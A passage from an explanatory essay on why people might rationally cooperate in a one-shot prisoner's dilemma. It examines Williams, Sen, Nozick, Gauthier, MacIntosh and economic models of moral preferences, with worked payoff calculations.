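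According to Williams, self-indulgent people care less about others than about themselves caring about others. A man may act out of great love for Isolde, or out of concern for his image of himself as a great Tristan. A generous person takes pleasure in how things will be for the person they help, while a self-indulgent person takes pleasure in having expressed their own generosity. Williams thinks this misdirected concern also changes what people do. Utilitarians can be self-indulgent too, for instance if they abandon someone who depends on them because they like to see themselves as servants of the general good.

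The difference would show in a case where Ana has promised nothing and the experimenter tells her privately that he will add $10 to Ben's payment if she defects. Ben would then get $11 or $12 if she defected, compared with $6 or $10 if she cooperated. If she cares about how Ben does, she should defect. If she cooperates anyway because she likes to think of herself as a cooperator, Ben gets less money for the sake of her self-image.

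The best reply to the charge is that a refusal to do wrong need not be about oneself. Williams argues that integrity is not a motive. People who show integrity act on what they care about most deeply, and their thoughts are about those things. A generous person thinks "I want to help", not "I am a generous person". Even someone who says that evil may come about, but "not through me", shows only that they are conscious of refusing, not why they refuse. Their motive may be fear of contamination or pride, but it may also be horror at killing.

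This seems right to me as a defence of people whose satisfaction is a by-product of caring about something else, but it does not defend those who cooperate mainly for the satisfaction. Their self-indulgence is a moral fault but not necessarily irrational. A person who gives up $4 for a flattering view of herself may be getting good value by her own standards.

The charge of self-indulgence is fairly weak in the original game, because Ana herself bears the loss that keeps her conscience clear, and Ben gains from it. Williams treats a willingness to sacrifice a great deal as evidence against self-indulgence, though not as proof. The charge is more serious when other people bear the loss, as they may when a leader acts on conscience.

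### Feeling righteous about a wrong act

To feel satisfied at having acted rightly, a person only has to believe that they did. In Dietz's example, Al Gore may have been briefly happy in 2000 because he believed he had won the presidential election. Moral beliefs are at least as easy to get wrong. Hume observed that people commonly accuse their opponents of malice or injustice to vent passions that come from self-interest. Guilt can be misplaced too. Williams mentions the lapsed Catholic who no longer believes but still feels guilty about missing Mass.

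If Ana persuades herself, without evidence, that Ben is a cheat who deserves to lose, she then gets her satisfaction, worth 5, from defecting. Her clear conscience makes defecting even more attractive than when she cared only about money.

If Ana's welfare depends only on how she feels, this satisfaction adds as much to it as the satisfaction of cooperating would have. But it is poor evidence that she acted rightly, because she would feel the same whether or not Ben was a cheat. If she wanted to treat Ben as he deserved, and not just to feel that she had, she has failed. She would also lose the satisfaction if she learned the truth, and might feel remorse instead. So she should find out whether Ben really is a cheat before she counts her satisfaction as a reason to defect.

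## Reasons to cooperate that do not depend on one's own welfare

Ana may have a reason to think she ought to cooperate with Ben, for instance that he gains more than she loses. She could act on that reason even if cooperating gave her no satisfaction. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosophers Robert Nozick, David Gauthier and Duncan MacIntosh each tried to explain how doing this, or something close to it, could be rational. None of them relies on the pleasure of a clear conscience, although Gauthier and MacIntosh think that cooperators benefit in another way.

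### Sympathy and commitment

In *Rational Fools*, Sen distinguished two kinds of concern for others. One is sympathy, which he defined, as quoted in Ann Cudd's *Commitment as Motivation*, as "the case in which concern for others directly affects one's own welfare". Suppose every extra dollar for Ben pleases Ana as much as 90 cents of her own. If he cooperates, her cooperation brings him $5 more, which is worth $4.50 to her and costs her $4. If he defects, it brings him $8 more, which is worth $7.20 to her and costs her $1. She is better off cooperating in both cases. Economists can account for her sympathy by changing the numbers in the table, and Peter and Schmid (2005) say in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* that rational choice theory can accommodate sympathy fairly easily.

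People acting on a commitment are motivated by a principle, a promise or a group's norms, not by their own welfare. Sen's examples include voting, contributing to public goods, working conscientiously and telling the truth when lying would be advantageous. Ana might feel no sympathy for Ben and expect no guilt, but still cooperate because she thinks it unfair to profit from his cooperation without returning it. If Ben does cooperate, her own cooperation costs her $4 and does not improve her welfare in any other way.

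We could infer from Ana's choice what she expected to be best for her if she acted only from self-interest or sympathy, but not if she acted from commitment. A committed person may still feel good afterwards, as people often do after keeping a difficult promise, but that feeling is not why she acted.

Cudd argues against the sceptical view that people keep promises only to seem trustworthy, so that others will deal with them later. She says this view conflicts with how people experience some of their own choices, and that economists who already accept that preferences are states of mind have no theoretical reason to reduce every motive to self-interest. The sceptical view also fails to explain cooperation in Ana's game unless Ana has misunderstood the rules, because nobody will learn what she did.

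Commitments need not be admirable. The two prisoners in Tucker's story cooperate by keeping quiet about a crime. Sen pointed out that people often commit themselves to a class, a community or an occupation, so they are loyal to more than themselves but not to everyone. Cudd mentions oppressed people who come to believe that they deserve their lower status. Ana's principle therefore explains how she can choose to be worse off, but whether she has a good reason to do so depends on what the principle is.

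### Acting as if one had other preferences

Sen also argued that people in a prisoner's dilemma can satisfy their own preferences better by not acting on them. Cudd traces the argument to a 1970 paper. If Ana had assurance-game preferences, she would rank mutual cooperation first and want to cooperate as long as Ben did. Suppose that both care only about dollars but act as if they had assurance-game preferences, and that each trusts the other to cooperate. They get $6 each. If they had acted on their real preferences, they would have got $2 each.

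Sen described another ranking on which a player prefers to cooperate whatever the other does. Two people who both acted on that ranking would not need to trust each other. He suggested that people can also rank these rankings, in what he called a meta-ranking. Ana might want more money and also think it would be better to act like someone who wanted to return cooperation. Sen's "rational fool" cannot express this thought, because he has a single ranking for every purpose.

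This argument shows that Ana and Ben do better if they both act on the other ranking, but not that Ana does better if she acts on it. If Ben cooperates, she gets $6 by cooperating too and $10 by defecting. Suppose she thinks the chance that he will cooperate is one half, and acts as if a lone defector earned only $4. Cooperating then seems better, because its expected payoff is $3.50 and the expected payoff of defecting seems to be $3, when it is really $6.

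The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson asked Sen for an account of rationality on which committed action makes sense. Cudd replies on his behalf that people who act on these other preferences satisfy their own preferences better. Peacock, in *Conclusion*, describes Sen's point more carefully as one about "mutually cooperative players". Ana controls only her own choice, so the reply works only if she asks what she and Ben should do, not just what she should do. Sen thought people reason like this, and wrote that "we" may be "the natural unit of first-person decision". If Ana asks what "we" should do, the answer is clearly to cooperate, because $6 each is better for both than $2 each. But a person who cares only about her own dollars can consistently ask what she herself should do instead.

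### Pettit's objection

Sen had always said that committed people aim at something other than their own welfare. By 1985, as Peter and Schmid explain, he was making the more radical claim that committed people's choices need not reflect their own goals at all. The philosopher Philip Pettit strongly objected. He agreed that commitment is important and that economists neglect it, but he thought that people always act on their own goals.

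Pettit's reason is that to be an agent is to act to achieve one's own goals. He accepts that Ana can commit herself by changing her goals after thinking about Ben's, but he rejects the idea that Ben's goals, or a group's, could replace hers in determining what she does. Cudd presents the problem as a dilemma. If Ana's commitment is not among her goals, something outside her is moving her and cooperating is hardly her own action, but if it is among them, she is still pursuing her own goals.

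The answer affects which game Ana is playing. If her commitment has changed her goals, Binmore would say that she is not in a prisoner's dilemma. If a commitment can override her goals without changing them, she could cooperate, perhaps rationally, in a game that is still a prisoner's dilemma even when the payoffs include all her goals.

Hans Bernhard Schmid replied that Sen's claim makes good sense for collective goals. A violinist who plays a dull part in a symphony is helping to achieve the orchestra's goal, which she could not even attempt alone. This seems to describe orchestras well, but it is less clear that it applies to two strangers who have never spoken and do not know whether they are trying to do anything together.

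Cudd herself replies by widening the idea of agency. On her view, people also act as agents when they follow norms they have absorbed without thinking about them, which she calls tacit commitments. She imagines a student, Anil, who chooses a mango. He might choose it to impress his girlfriend with his authentic Indian cooking, which would be a goal of his own. Or he might choose it because he habitually cooks the food of his homeland, in which case his identity explains the choice better than any goal. Many people probably tell the truth out of a similar tacit commitment. But Ana has read a payoff table and worked out what she will lose by cooperating, so her commitment is not tacit.

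In 1986, Sen offered a looser account of rationality. A choice is rational if the person would not reject it after reflection, and it need not maximise anything in particular. Ana's cooperation could easily meet this standard. She would then be rational, but we still would not know whose goal she was acting on.

Pettit seems to be right about deliberate choices. If Ana thinks it over and cooperates because it is fair, then being fair to Ben is one of her goals. Sen can accept this with little damage to his position, because a goal can be Ana's own without being about her own welfare, as Butler said of desires. Sen's original claim that people can knowingly choose what is worse for them does not depend on the more radical claim that they can act on goals that are not their own.

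### What an action stands for

Nozick thought that what an action symbolises can also be a reason to do it. He explained this in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, lectures he gave in 1991 and developed into his book *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). He began with how people resist temptation. When someone adopts the rule "never eat snacks between meals", the snack in front of her comes to stand for all the snacks she might eat, so the harm they would do together counts against eating this one.

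Part of the explanation is that if she breaks the rule today, she has reason to expect to break it again, and her discouragement may make this more likely. Nozick argued that actions can also have what he called symbolic utility. When an action symbolises something a person values, the action takes on some of that value, even if it does nothing to bring the thing about. A compulsive hand-washer, for example, may wash as if it would remove his guilt.

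Nozick thought that a life without symbolic meanings would be much poorer, even if acting on them can look neurotic. He also thought that ethical behaviour is one of the best ways to symbolise what we value most. By cooperating with Ben, Ana might symbolise being a caring person, recognising him as her equal, or being a rational creature who gives laws to herself. Kant described moral agents as members of a "kingdom of ends". Nozick observed that a moral act can symbolise being a member because it is what a member would do, although it does not cause anyone to become one.

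Symbolic utility is therefore different from moral satisfaction. A pill that made Ana feel she had been fair would not make defecting stand for fairness. But she has a symbolic reason to be fair only if she values fairness. Nozick admitted that this is "a contingency Kant would be loath to rely upon", and the sensible knave would presumably have no such reason.

Symbols can also lead people to do great harm. Nozick mentioned men who died in duels to "maintain honor", and he warned that symbolic meanings can make conflicts more violent by raising what seems to be at stake. If people keep doing something that does not achieve its supposed purpose, and may even refuse to look at the evidence, that is one sign that they value it as a symbol. He suggested that some people support drug enforcement or minimum-wage laws for this reason. He advised looking for another symbol that is almost as satisfying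 and does less damage. If that advice also applies to small costs, Ana should defect whenever a cheaper gesture would express her kindness almost as well. But her defection would leave Ben $5 or $8 poorer, so a person who cares about him, and not only about what her action means, should want more than a good symbol.

### Adding three kinds of value

Nozick combined symbolic utility with two ways of calculating an action's expected value. He took them from Newcomb's problem, which he introduced to philosophers in 1969. A visible box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the closed box if and only if he predicted that you would take that box alone.

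In *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, Schmidtz and Wright (2008) work through Newcomb's problem for a predictor who is right 90% of the time. You can expect $900,000 if you take one box and $101,000 if you take both. But the money is already in the closed box or it is not, and in either case you get $1,000 more by taking both.

Evidential expected utility weighs each outcome by how likely it is given that you perform the action, so it favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Causal expected utility counts only what the action can bring about, so it favours taking both. They also disagree about the prisoner's dilemma when the players think alike, with evidential expected utility favouring cooperation and causal expected utility favouring defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperating with one's twin "auspicious but not efficacious",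 meaning that it is a good sign of the twin's cooperation but does not cause it.

Nozick thought it unreasonable to have absolute confidence in either calculation. Someone who was certain of the causal one would take both boxes even if the visible box held a single dollar. Someone who was certain of the evidential one would leave the visible box even if it held $700,000. Schmidtz and Wright agree with Nozick that we are not that sure of any one principle. He therefore proposed that we rank actions by their decision value, a weighted sum of causal expected utility (*CEU*), evidential expected utility (*EEU*) and symbolic utility (*SU*):

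*DV* = *w*<sub>c</sub> × *CEU* + *w*<sub>e</sub> × *EEU* + *w*<sub>s</sub> × *SU*

Suppose Ana thinks there is an even chance that Ben will cooperate, but also that he is similar enough to her that their choices will match 90% of the time. The causal value of cooperating is the average of $6 and $1, or 3.5, and the causal value of defecting is the average of $10 and $2, or 6. The evidential values use the probabilities given her own choice. If she cooperates, a 90% chance of $6 and a 10% chance of $1 give 5.5. If she defects, a 90% chance of $2 and a 10% chance of $10 give 2.8. Suppose also that the weights are 0.6 for causal, 0.2 for evidential and 0.2 for symbolic utility.

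| | Weight | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal expected utility** | 0.6 | 3.5 | 6 |
| **Evidential expected utility** | 0.2 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| **Weighted sum of these two** | | 3.2 | 4.16 |

Before Ana considers what her choice would symbolise, defecting scores 0.96 higher than cooperating. Symbolic utility has a weight of 0.2, so she should cooperate if cooperating has over 4.8 (0.96 ÷ 0.2) more symbolic utility than defecting.

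The sizes of the payments matter here, unlike in the argument that defecting is dominant. Touchstone, in *Interdependent Decisionmaking, Game Theory and Conformity*, notes that Nozick found cooperation more attractive when it pays nearly as well as exploiting a cooperator and the other payments are small. If mutual cooperation paid $9 each instead of $6, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but the weighted sum for cooperating would rise to 4.64. Ana should then cooperate even if doing so had no symbolic utility.

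The result also depends on whether the players' choices are correlated. If Ben is a stranger whose choice has nothing to do with Ana's, the evidential values are the same as the causal ones. Defecting is then ahead by 2, and cooperating comes out ahead only if its symbolic utility exceeds that of defecting by more than 10.

### What fixes the weights

The result depends heavily on the weights. If they were 0.4 for causal, 0.4 for evidential and 0.2 for symbolic utility, the weighted sums would be 3.6 for cooperating and 3.52 for defecting, so Ana should cooperate even if both choices had the same symbolic utility. If they were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, she should cooperate only if the difference in symbolic utility in favour of cooperating were more than 17.3. A theorist who may choose the weights after seeing what Ana does can make either choice rational. *Robert Nozick on Prisoner's Dilemma* (Esmaeili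 and HajiAliAkbari, 2021) quotes Nozick as saying that the weights "can be altered over time". This may be realistic, but it means that the theory rules out even less.

We can estimate the causal and evidential weights by seeing what the same person does in Newcomb's problem as the sum in the visible box rises. With a 90% reliable predictor, taking only the closed box has an evidential advantage of $800,000 minus the visible sum, and taking both has a causal advantage equal to the visible sum. If Ana gives the causal value three times the weight of the evidential one, as in the table, she should switch to taking both boxes when the visible sum passes $200,000, assuming that neither choice has symbolic utility for her. If she switches at $400,000, she gives them equal weight and should cooperate in the game with Ben even if the two choices there have the same symbolic utility, so this part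 of the theory would be wrong about her if she didn't.

Symbolic utility is harder to measure. Doubling it and halving its weight changes nothing, so only the product of the two matters. Nozick also said that symbolic utility does not follow the usual rules for probabilities, because a one-in-ten chance of reaching a goal may not symbolise the goal at all. For this reason he refused to include it in ordinary expected utility, and we cannot measure it in the standard way, by offering Ana gambles.

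Even if we could measure the weights, we would not know what they ought to be. Reason's *Evolution in Action*, a review of Nozick's book, explains the mixture as a response to our uncertainty about both solutions to Newcomb's problem. This makes the causal and evidential weights something like degrees of confidence in two rival theories. The symbolic weight must be something else, because a theory of what actions mean does not compete with a theory of how to count dollars.

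Schmidtz and Wright think instead that people hesitate between the two calculations because they doubt the facts. A contestant who cannot rule out that her choice somehow influences the predictor has good reason to take one box, but she should take both if she knows that it has no influence. On this view, the evidential calculation is a useful rule of thumb for people who do not know what causes what. Ana and Ben choose separately and in private, so Ana knows that her choice cannot affect his, and its evidential value should count for nothing. This seems the better view of their game, and it would leave symbolic utility as Nozick's only reason for her to cooperate.

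### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Gauthier agreed with Binmore that defecting maximises a player's expected utility in a prisoner's dilemma, but in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) he rejected Binmore's conclusion that defecting is therefore rational. His own theory, set out in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), is about what kind of person it is advantageous to be.

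A straightforward maximiser always does what pays best at the time, so in this game she defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people who share her disposition and defects against everyone else. If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, two constrained maximisers will get $6 each and a straightforward maximiser will never get more than $2. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, summarises Gauthier as arguing that it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition because it brings a person the most she can get in practice, and that once she has it, it is rational to act on it.

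This disposition differs from an ordinary conscience. MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, explains that an agent with the most profitable version of it cooperates only when that is needed to get the other person to cooperate. Gauthier's agent would defect against a saint who would cooperate with anyone, and take the $10.

People cannot always tell which disposition someone else has. To see when being a constrained maximiser is still advantageous, let *r* be the share of the population who are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, let *m* be the chance that they recognise each other and cooperate, and assume that otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, let *e* be the chance that she mistakes him for a constrained maximiser and he exploits her.

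Everyone can count on the $2 from mutual defection and then gains or loses from there. A constrained maximiser gains $4 when she and her partner recognise each other and loses $1 when someone exploits her, so she expects

2 + 4*rm* − (1 − *r*)*e*.

A straightforward maximiser gains $8 when he exploits someone, so he expects

2 + 8*re*.

The disposition pays if the first amount is larger, which is true when

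*m*/*e* > 1.75 + 0.25/*r*.

If half the population has the disposition, constrained maximisers do better than straightforward maximisers only if mutual recognition is more than 2.25 times as likely as exploitation. Suppose constrained maximisers recognise each other in 60% of their meetings and are exploited in 20% of their meetings with straightforward maximisers. They then expect $3.10, while straightforward maximisers expect $2.80. If mutual recognition drops to 40%, constrained maximisers expect only $2.70 and would do better without the disposition.

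The ratio must be above 2 even when nearly everyone has the disposition, because straightforward maximisers then have many people to exploit. When few people have it, constrained maximisers seldom meet each other, and they have to be much better at telling each other from straightforward maximisers. If one person in ten has the disposition, the ratio must exceed 4.25, and if one in a hundred has it, the ratio must exceed 26.75. Someone living among defectors would therefore have little reason to become the first constrained maximiser.

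### Whether a rational disposition makes the act rational

Suppose Ben has seen that Ana has the disposition and has cooperated because of it. MacIntosh objects that the disposition's only remaining effect is to make her take $6 instead of $10. If it was rational for her to acquire the disposition because she gained by it, it must now be rational to drop it for the same reason. Ben can work this out in advance, so if Ana is rational and free to change, her disposition gives him no reason to cooperate.

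Perhaps Ana could make the disposition permanent, so that Ben could rely on it and both would get $6. MacIntosh thinks the disposition would then force her to cooperate without making it rational to do so. The principle that gave her a reason to acquire the disposition now gives her a reason to get rid of it, but she cannot.

Gauthier could reply that we should judge a disposition by its overall results, and that people who would drop it at the last moment do worse overall because nobody cooperates with them. MacIntosh answers that what is best overall also changes with time. Before Ben chooses, Ana does best from then on by having a disposition that she will keep, but once he has chosen, she does best from then on by defecting.

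The same puzzle arises for nuclear deterrence, on which both Gauthier and MacIntosh wrote. A leader who hates killing might prevent an attack by being firmly disposed to retaliate. If the attack comes anyway, retaliating will kill a great many people and prevent nothing. On Gauthier's principle, retaliating could still be rational because acquiring the disposition was rational. This is a good reason to doubt that a useful disposition makes every act it leads to rational. Gauthier's argument does show that a person known to reason as MacIntosh does will end up with $2, but that is a reason to become a different kind of person if one can.

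It is also unclear how people acquire a different character, since knowing that they would benefit from it is not enough to give it to them. In *Morals by Convention*, Chiotis (2012) considers the theory unrealistic mainly because Gauthier does not explain how people internalise the disposition.

### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh thinks that Gauthier went wrong by leaving Ana's preferences as they were. If she still wants the $10 more than the $6, a disposition can only hold her back from taking it. He argues that she should change her preferences so that she prefers to cooperate with people who have suitable preferences. When she cooperates with such a person, she does what she most wants to do, which is rational in the ordinary sense.

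He derives this from a test of whether a set of preferences is rational to have. A set passes if having a different one would not satisfy it better. Suppose that Ben can see what Ana wants, and will cooperate only if she values cooperating with people like him. Her desire for dollars then fails the test. She will get $2 if she keeps it and $6 if she comes to value cooperating, so by her present standards she has reason to want something else.

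The new preferences also seem to avoid the objection to Gauthier. After Ben has cooperated, a constrained maximiser who still cares only about dollars has a reason to drop her disposition. But once Ana really prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting Ben, she has no reason to change back. Her old preferences would lead her to defect for the $10, and she no longer wants to do that.

This change is hard to make, because Ana cannot start to value something just because valuing it would be profitable, any more than she can believe that it is raining because someone offers her $6 to believe it. She might come to value fairness gradually, by spending time with people who care about it or by acting fairly until it mattered to her. If she plays the game only once, she would have to do this before it starts. Ben would also have to be able to tell that she had succeeded, which is the same recognition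 problem that Gauthier faces.

Cooperation that began as a way to make money may still be moral, because a person's reason for acquiring a concern need not be her reason for acting on it later. A man may move to a village because the rent is low, and ten years later help his neighbours because he cares about them for their own sake. MacIntosh himself discusses whether such cooperation is moral, because on his account people cooperate to satisfy preferences that they acquired for gain.

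### Whether the cooperator gives anything up

Suppose Ben and Ana both cooperate, so Ana gets $6 instead of the $10 she would have got by defecting. On any of these philosophers' views, she is $4 poorer. They disagree about whether she lost anything else and what, if anything, she gained in return.

Sen's Ana may lose the most. If she acts from commitment, her life may go worse by the full value of the $4, with no good feeling to make up for it. If Pettit is right, she still did what she most wanted, because being fair was one of her goals. On Sen's more radical view, she may have acted against her own goals.

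Nozick's Ana gives up dollars for an action that symbolises something she values, and by her own weights the exchange is worth it. Whether she is also worse off depends on whether doing things that symbolise what she values makes her life go better. Under Nozick's formula, it can be rational for her to cooperate either way.

Gauthier would compare Ana's $6 with the $2 she would have got as a known defector, and conclude that she is $4 better off for being the kind of person who cooperates. This is true, but she still gives up $4 when she acts, and by then she has already had the benefit of her disposition. MacIntosh's Ana is also $4 better off than a known defector, but she does not regret missing the $10 because she no longer wants to get it by defecting, so she gives something up only by the standards she used to have.

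In the last two cases, Ana profits only because Ben can see what she is like. In an anonymous game he can't, so what she is like doesn't affect his choice. Gauthier's argument then gives her no reason to cooperate, and MacIntosh's gives her no reason to change her preferences. If she had already come to value cooperation through dealing with people who could see what she was like, she might keep that preference and cooperate if she thought Ben probably shared it. Sen's and Nozick's reasons don't require Ben to know anything about her, but if she cooperates for one of them, she loses between $1 and $4 and gets no money back for being trustworthy.

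## Models that put moral satisfaction into the payoffs

When Ana's satisfaction from cooperating was worth 5 to her, she did better by cooperating whatever Ben did. A smaller satisfaction, or one that depends on Ben's choice, can put her in a different game. Economists have written several moral motives as formulas, and applying them to Ana and Ben shows how strong each motive must be before Ana prefers to cooperate. The payments are still $6 each if both cooperate and $2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $10 and the other player gets $1.

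### A fixed bonus for cooperating

Suppose cooperating gives Ana a satisfaction worth *m* dollars, whatever Ben does. James Andreoni called this kind of feeling a "warm glow" in his work on why people give money away. If Ben defects, Ana gets 1 + *m* by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so she should cooperate if *m* is above 1. If he cooperates, she gets 6 + *m* by cooperating and 10 by defecting, so *m* has to be above 4. If she thinks he will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating costs her 1 + 3*p* dollars on average, so she should cooperate if *m* is higher than that. A satisfaction worth 3 dollars is enough only if she thinks the chance that he will cooperate is below two in three.

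When *m* is between 1 and 4, neither action is dominant. Ana wants to cooperate if Ben defects and to defect if Ben cooperates. Game theorists call this kind of game chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other, each wanting to swerve only if the other will not. If Ana and Ben each get satisfaction worth 2.5, their payoffs are as follows.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
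| **Ana cooperates** | 8.5, 8.5 | 3.5, 10 |
| **Ana defects** | 10, 3.5 | 2, 2 |

In one equilibrium only Ana cooperates, and in another only Ben does. In a third, each cooperates half the time, since each then expects a payoff of 6 from either action. Two people with the same conscience can therefore rationally do opposite things. Someone who saw Ana cooperate and Ben defect might wrongly conclude that only Ana had a conscience.

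It seems odd that a moral person would cooperate with defectors and exploit cooperators. This happens because defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, while the satisfaction from cooperating stays the same. Many people would probably feel better about cooperating if the other person did too. Suppose Ana gets the satisfaction *m* only when Ben also cooperates, which she thinks has probability *p*. She then cooperates only if her expected satisfaction, *pm*, exceeds her expected material loss, 1 + 3*p*, so *m* must exceed 3 + 1/*p*. This threshold is 4 if she is sure he will cooperate, 5 if she thinks the chances are even, and 13 if she thinks the chance is one in ten. She never wants to cooperate with a known defector. Once *m* is above 4, she has the preferences of an assurance game, and trusting Ben makes her more willing to cooperate.

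### Caring about the other player's money

Ana might instead care about how much Ben gets. In the model in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025), each player gives a weight *a* to the other player's payoff and 1 − *a* to their own. If Ben cooperates, Ana values cooperating at 6 and defecting at 10(1 − *a*) + *a*, or 10 − 9*a*, so she cooperates if *a* is above 4/9. If he defects, she values cooperating at 1 + 9*a* and defecting at 2, so she cooperates if *a* is above 1/9. When *a* is between 1/9 and 4/9, she is in a game of chicken again.

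In this game, an altruist with weight *a* makes exactly the same choices as someone with a fixed satisfaction worth 9*a*, whatever she believes about Ben. We therefore cannot tell from her choices at these payments whether she wants Ben to have money or wants the warm glow.

Doubling all the payments would help to tell the two motives apart. Cooperating with a cooperator would then cost Ana $8 instead of $4. If she had been cooperating for a satisfaction worth 5, she would now defect. If she had instead been giving Ben's money a weight of 5/9, she would still cooperate, because his gain from her cooperation would also have doubled.

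### A weight that multiplies the payoff

Le Menestrel (2003), in *A One-Shot Prisoners’ Dilemma with Procedural Utility*, multiplies Ana's dollars by a weight instead of adding the bonus *m*. Procedural utility here means the value a person puts on an action apart from its consequences. Ana gives cooperating a weight *w* of at least one half and defecting the remaining weight, 1 − *w*. She multiplies each action's weight by what it earns her and chooses the action with the larger product. With a weight of one half, only the dollars matter. With a weight of 1, she cooperates whatever it costs, like the people whom the sociologist Max Weber described as acting on a value without regard to success.

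Le Menestrel's example uses the same four payoffs as Ana and Ben's game. If Ben cooperates, Ana should cooperate when 6*w* is more than 10(1 − *w*), which requires a weight above 0.625. If he defects, she should cooperate only if *w* is more than 2(1 − *w*), which requires a weight above 0.667. Between 0.625 and 0.667 she wants to do whatever Ben does, so if his weight is also in that range, they are in an assurance game. If the weights are applied to expected payoffs, an Ana with a weight of 0.65 cooperates whenever she thinks the chance that Ben will cooperate is more than one in nine.

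With a fixed bonus, Ana needed a stronger conscience to cooperate with a cooperator than with a defector. Multiplying reverses this because ratios then matter instead of differences. Defecting against a defector gains Ana only $1 but doubles her money, while the $4 she gains by defecting against a cooperator increases it by two thirds.

This is also the main weakness of the model. Suppose the experimenter adds $10 to every payment, so the four payments are $20, $16, $12 and $11. Cooperating still costs Ana $4 or $1, but she now needs a weight of 0.556 to cooperate with a cooperator and 0.522 to cooperate with a defector. The order of the two thresholds has reversed, and if her weight falls between them, she is playing chicken.

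In standard utility theory, adding the same number to every payoff changes nothing, because the zero point is arbitrary. The Celsius scale also has an arbitrary zero, so it makes no sense to call 20 degrees twice as warm as 10, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Multiplying a utility by a moral weight requires a meaningful zero. Le Menestrel requires every payoff to be positive. If the payoffs were years in prison, written as negative numbers, a larger weight on cooperating would make its consequences look worse. He concedes that his model has no axiomatic foundation.

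One could reply that zero dollars does mean something to Ana, since it means leaving with nothing, and that people often think in proportions. That would be a psychological claim about how she sees the $10, which she might ignore if she got it at the door but count if it appeared in the payoff table. An experimenter could test this, but the argument would then rest on how people read payoff tables rather than on what rationality requires.

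### Disliking unequal outcomes

Some people may cooperate because they would feel bad about coming out ahead. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), start with a player's own money and subtract something for any difference between the players:

utility = own money − *v* × (how far behind) − *g* × (how far ahead)

Economists often call *v* the envy weight and *g* the guilt weight. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *g* is no greater than *v*, because people generally mind being behind more than being ahead. They also assume that *g* is at least zero and less than 1. Someone with a guilt weight of 1 would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find very implausible. Someone with a guilt weight of 0.5 who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person.

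A lone defector is $9 ahead, so Ana's own payoffs are now:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | 6 | 1 − 9*v* |
| **Ana defects** | 10 − 9*g* | 2 |

She wants to cooperate with a cooperator if *g* is above 4/9, the same threshold as the altruist's, because both give weight to the same $9 gap. But she never wants to cooperate with a defector, because doing so would leave her poorer and far behind. If both players have guilt weights above 4/9, they are in an assurance game.

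Ana needs a lot of trust to cooperate in this game. Cooperating is better for her if

*p*(9*g* − 4) > (1 − *p*)(1 + 9*v*).

If both weights are 0.6, she cooperates only if she thinks Ben is more than 82% likely to cooperate. No weights within Fehr and Schmidt's limits would make her cooperate if she thought the chance was two in three or less. The original assurance game, in which a lone defector earned $4, required a chance of only one in three. A dislike of inequality gives Ana a reason not to exploit Ben, but it also makes being exploited by him worse for her.

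This is why fair-minded people can behave just like selfish ones. Fehr and Schmidt show that, under some conditions, a single selfish player can lead everyone else to contribute nothing to a public good, even if the others care a lot about equality. Similarly, if Ana knows that Ben cares only about dollars, she will defect too.

"Guilt" is a slightly misleading name for *g*, which measures how much Ana dislikes being ahead, whether or not she did anything wrong. She would lose just as much utility if a clerical error gave her $10 and Ben $1 as if her own choice had. To treat this as moral satisfaction, we would have to add that she feels better because she did not cause the inequality.

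### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

Ana might also think like Kant and ask what would happen if everyone acted as she does. Alger and Weibull's *Homo moralis* describes a person who partly reasons this way. She gives a weight *k* to what she would earn if the other player did the same as her, and 1 − *k* to what she actually earns. She is the selfish *homo oeconomicus* if *k* is 0, and *homo kantiensis*, who does whatever would pay best if everyone did it, if *k* is 1.

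Ana gives weight *k* to what she would get if both players did as she does, and weight 1 − *k* to what she actually gets. If Ben cooperates, cooperating is worth 6 to her, because she gets $6 and both players are already doing the same thing. Defecting gets her $10 but would get her only $2 if Ben defected too, so it is worth 10(1 − *k*) + 2*k*, or 10 − 8*k*. Cooperating is therefore better if *k* is above one half. If Ben defects, cooperating gets her $1 but would get her $6 if he cooperated too, so it is worth (1 − *k*) + 6*k*, or 1 + 5*k*. Defecting is worth 2, so cooperating is better if *k* is above one fifth. When *k* is between one fifth and one half, Ana does best by doing the opposite of what Ben does, as in the game of chicken. Above one half, cooperating is her dominant action, because it is better whatever Ben does. If she is unsure what he will do, and *p* is the probability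 that he cooperates, cooperating is better when *k* is above (1 + 3*p*)/(5 + 3*p*), which is about 0.38 when *p* is one half.

These thresholds assume that she can only cooperate or defect. If she can also choose at random, she will consider what would happen if Ben used the same odds. Sometimes one of them would get $10 and the other $1, an average of $5.50, which is not much less than $6. A small chance of defecting therefore looks nearly harmless if both of them adopt it, and it raises her own expected earnings whatever Ben actually does. With *k* at 0.6, her best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate about 72% of the time. She would need a *k* of at least 0.8 to cooperate for certain whatever Ben does.

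*k* may have nothing to do with satisfaction. Suppose Ana's *k* is 0.6, and she cooperates while Ben defects. The formula values this outcome at 4 for her, twice as much as defecting, but she receives only $1, not the $6 she would have got if Ben had cooperated too. The extra 3 could be pleasure at having followed a good rule. It could equally be what Sen called commitment, in which case she may be worse off.

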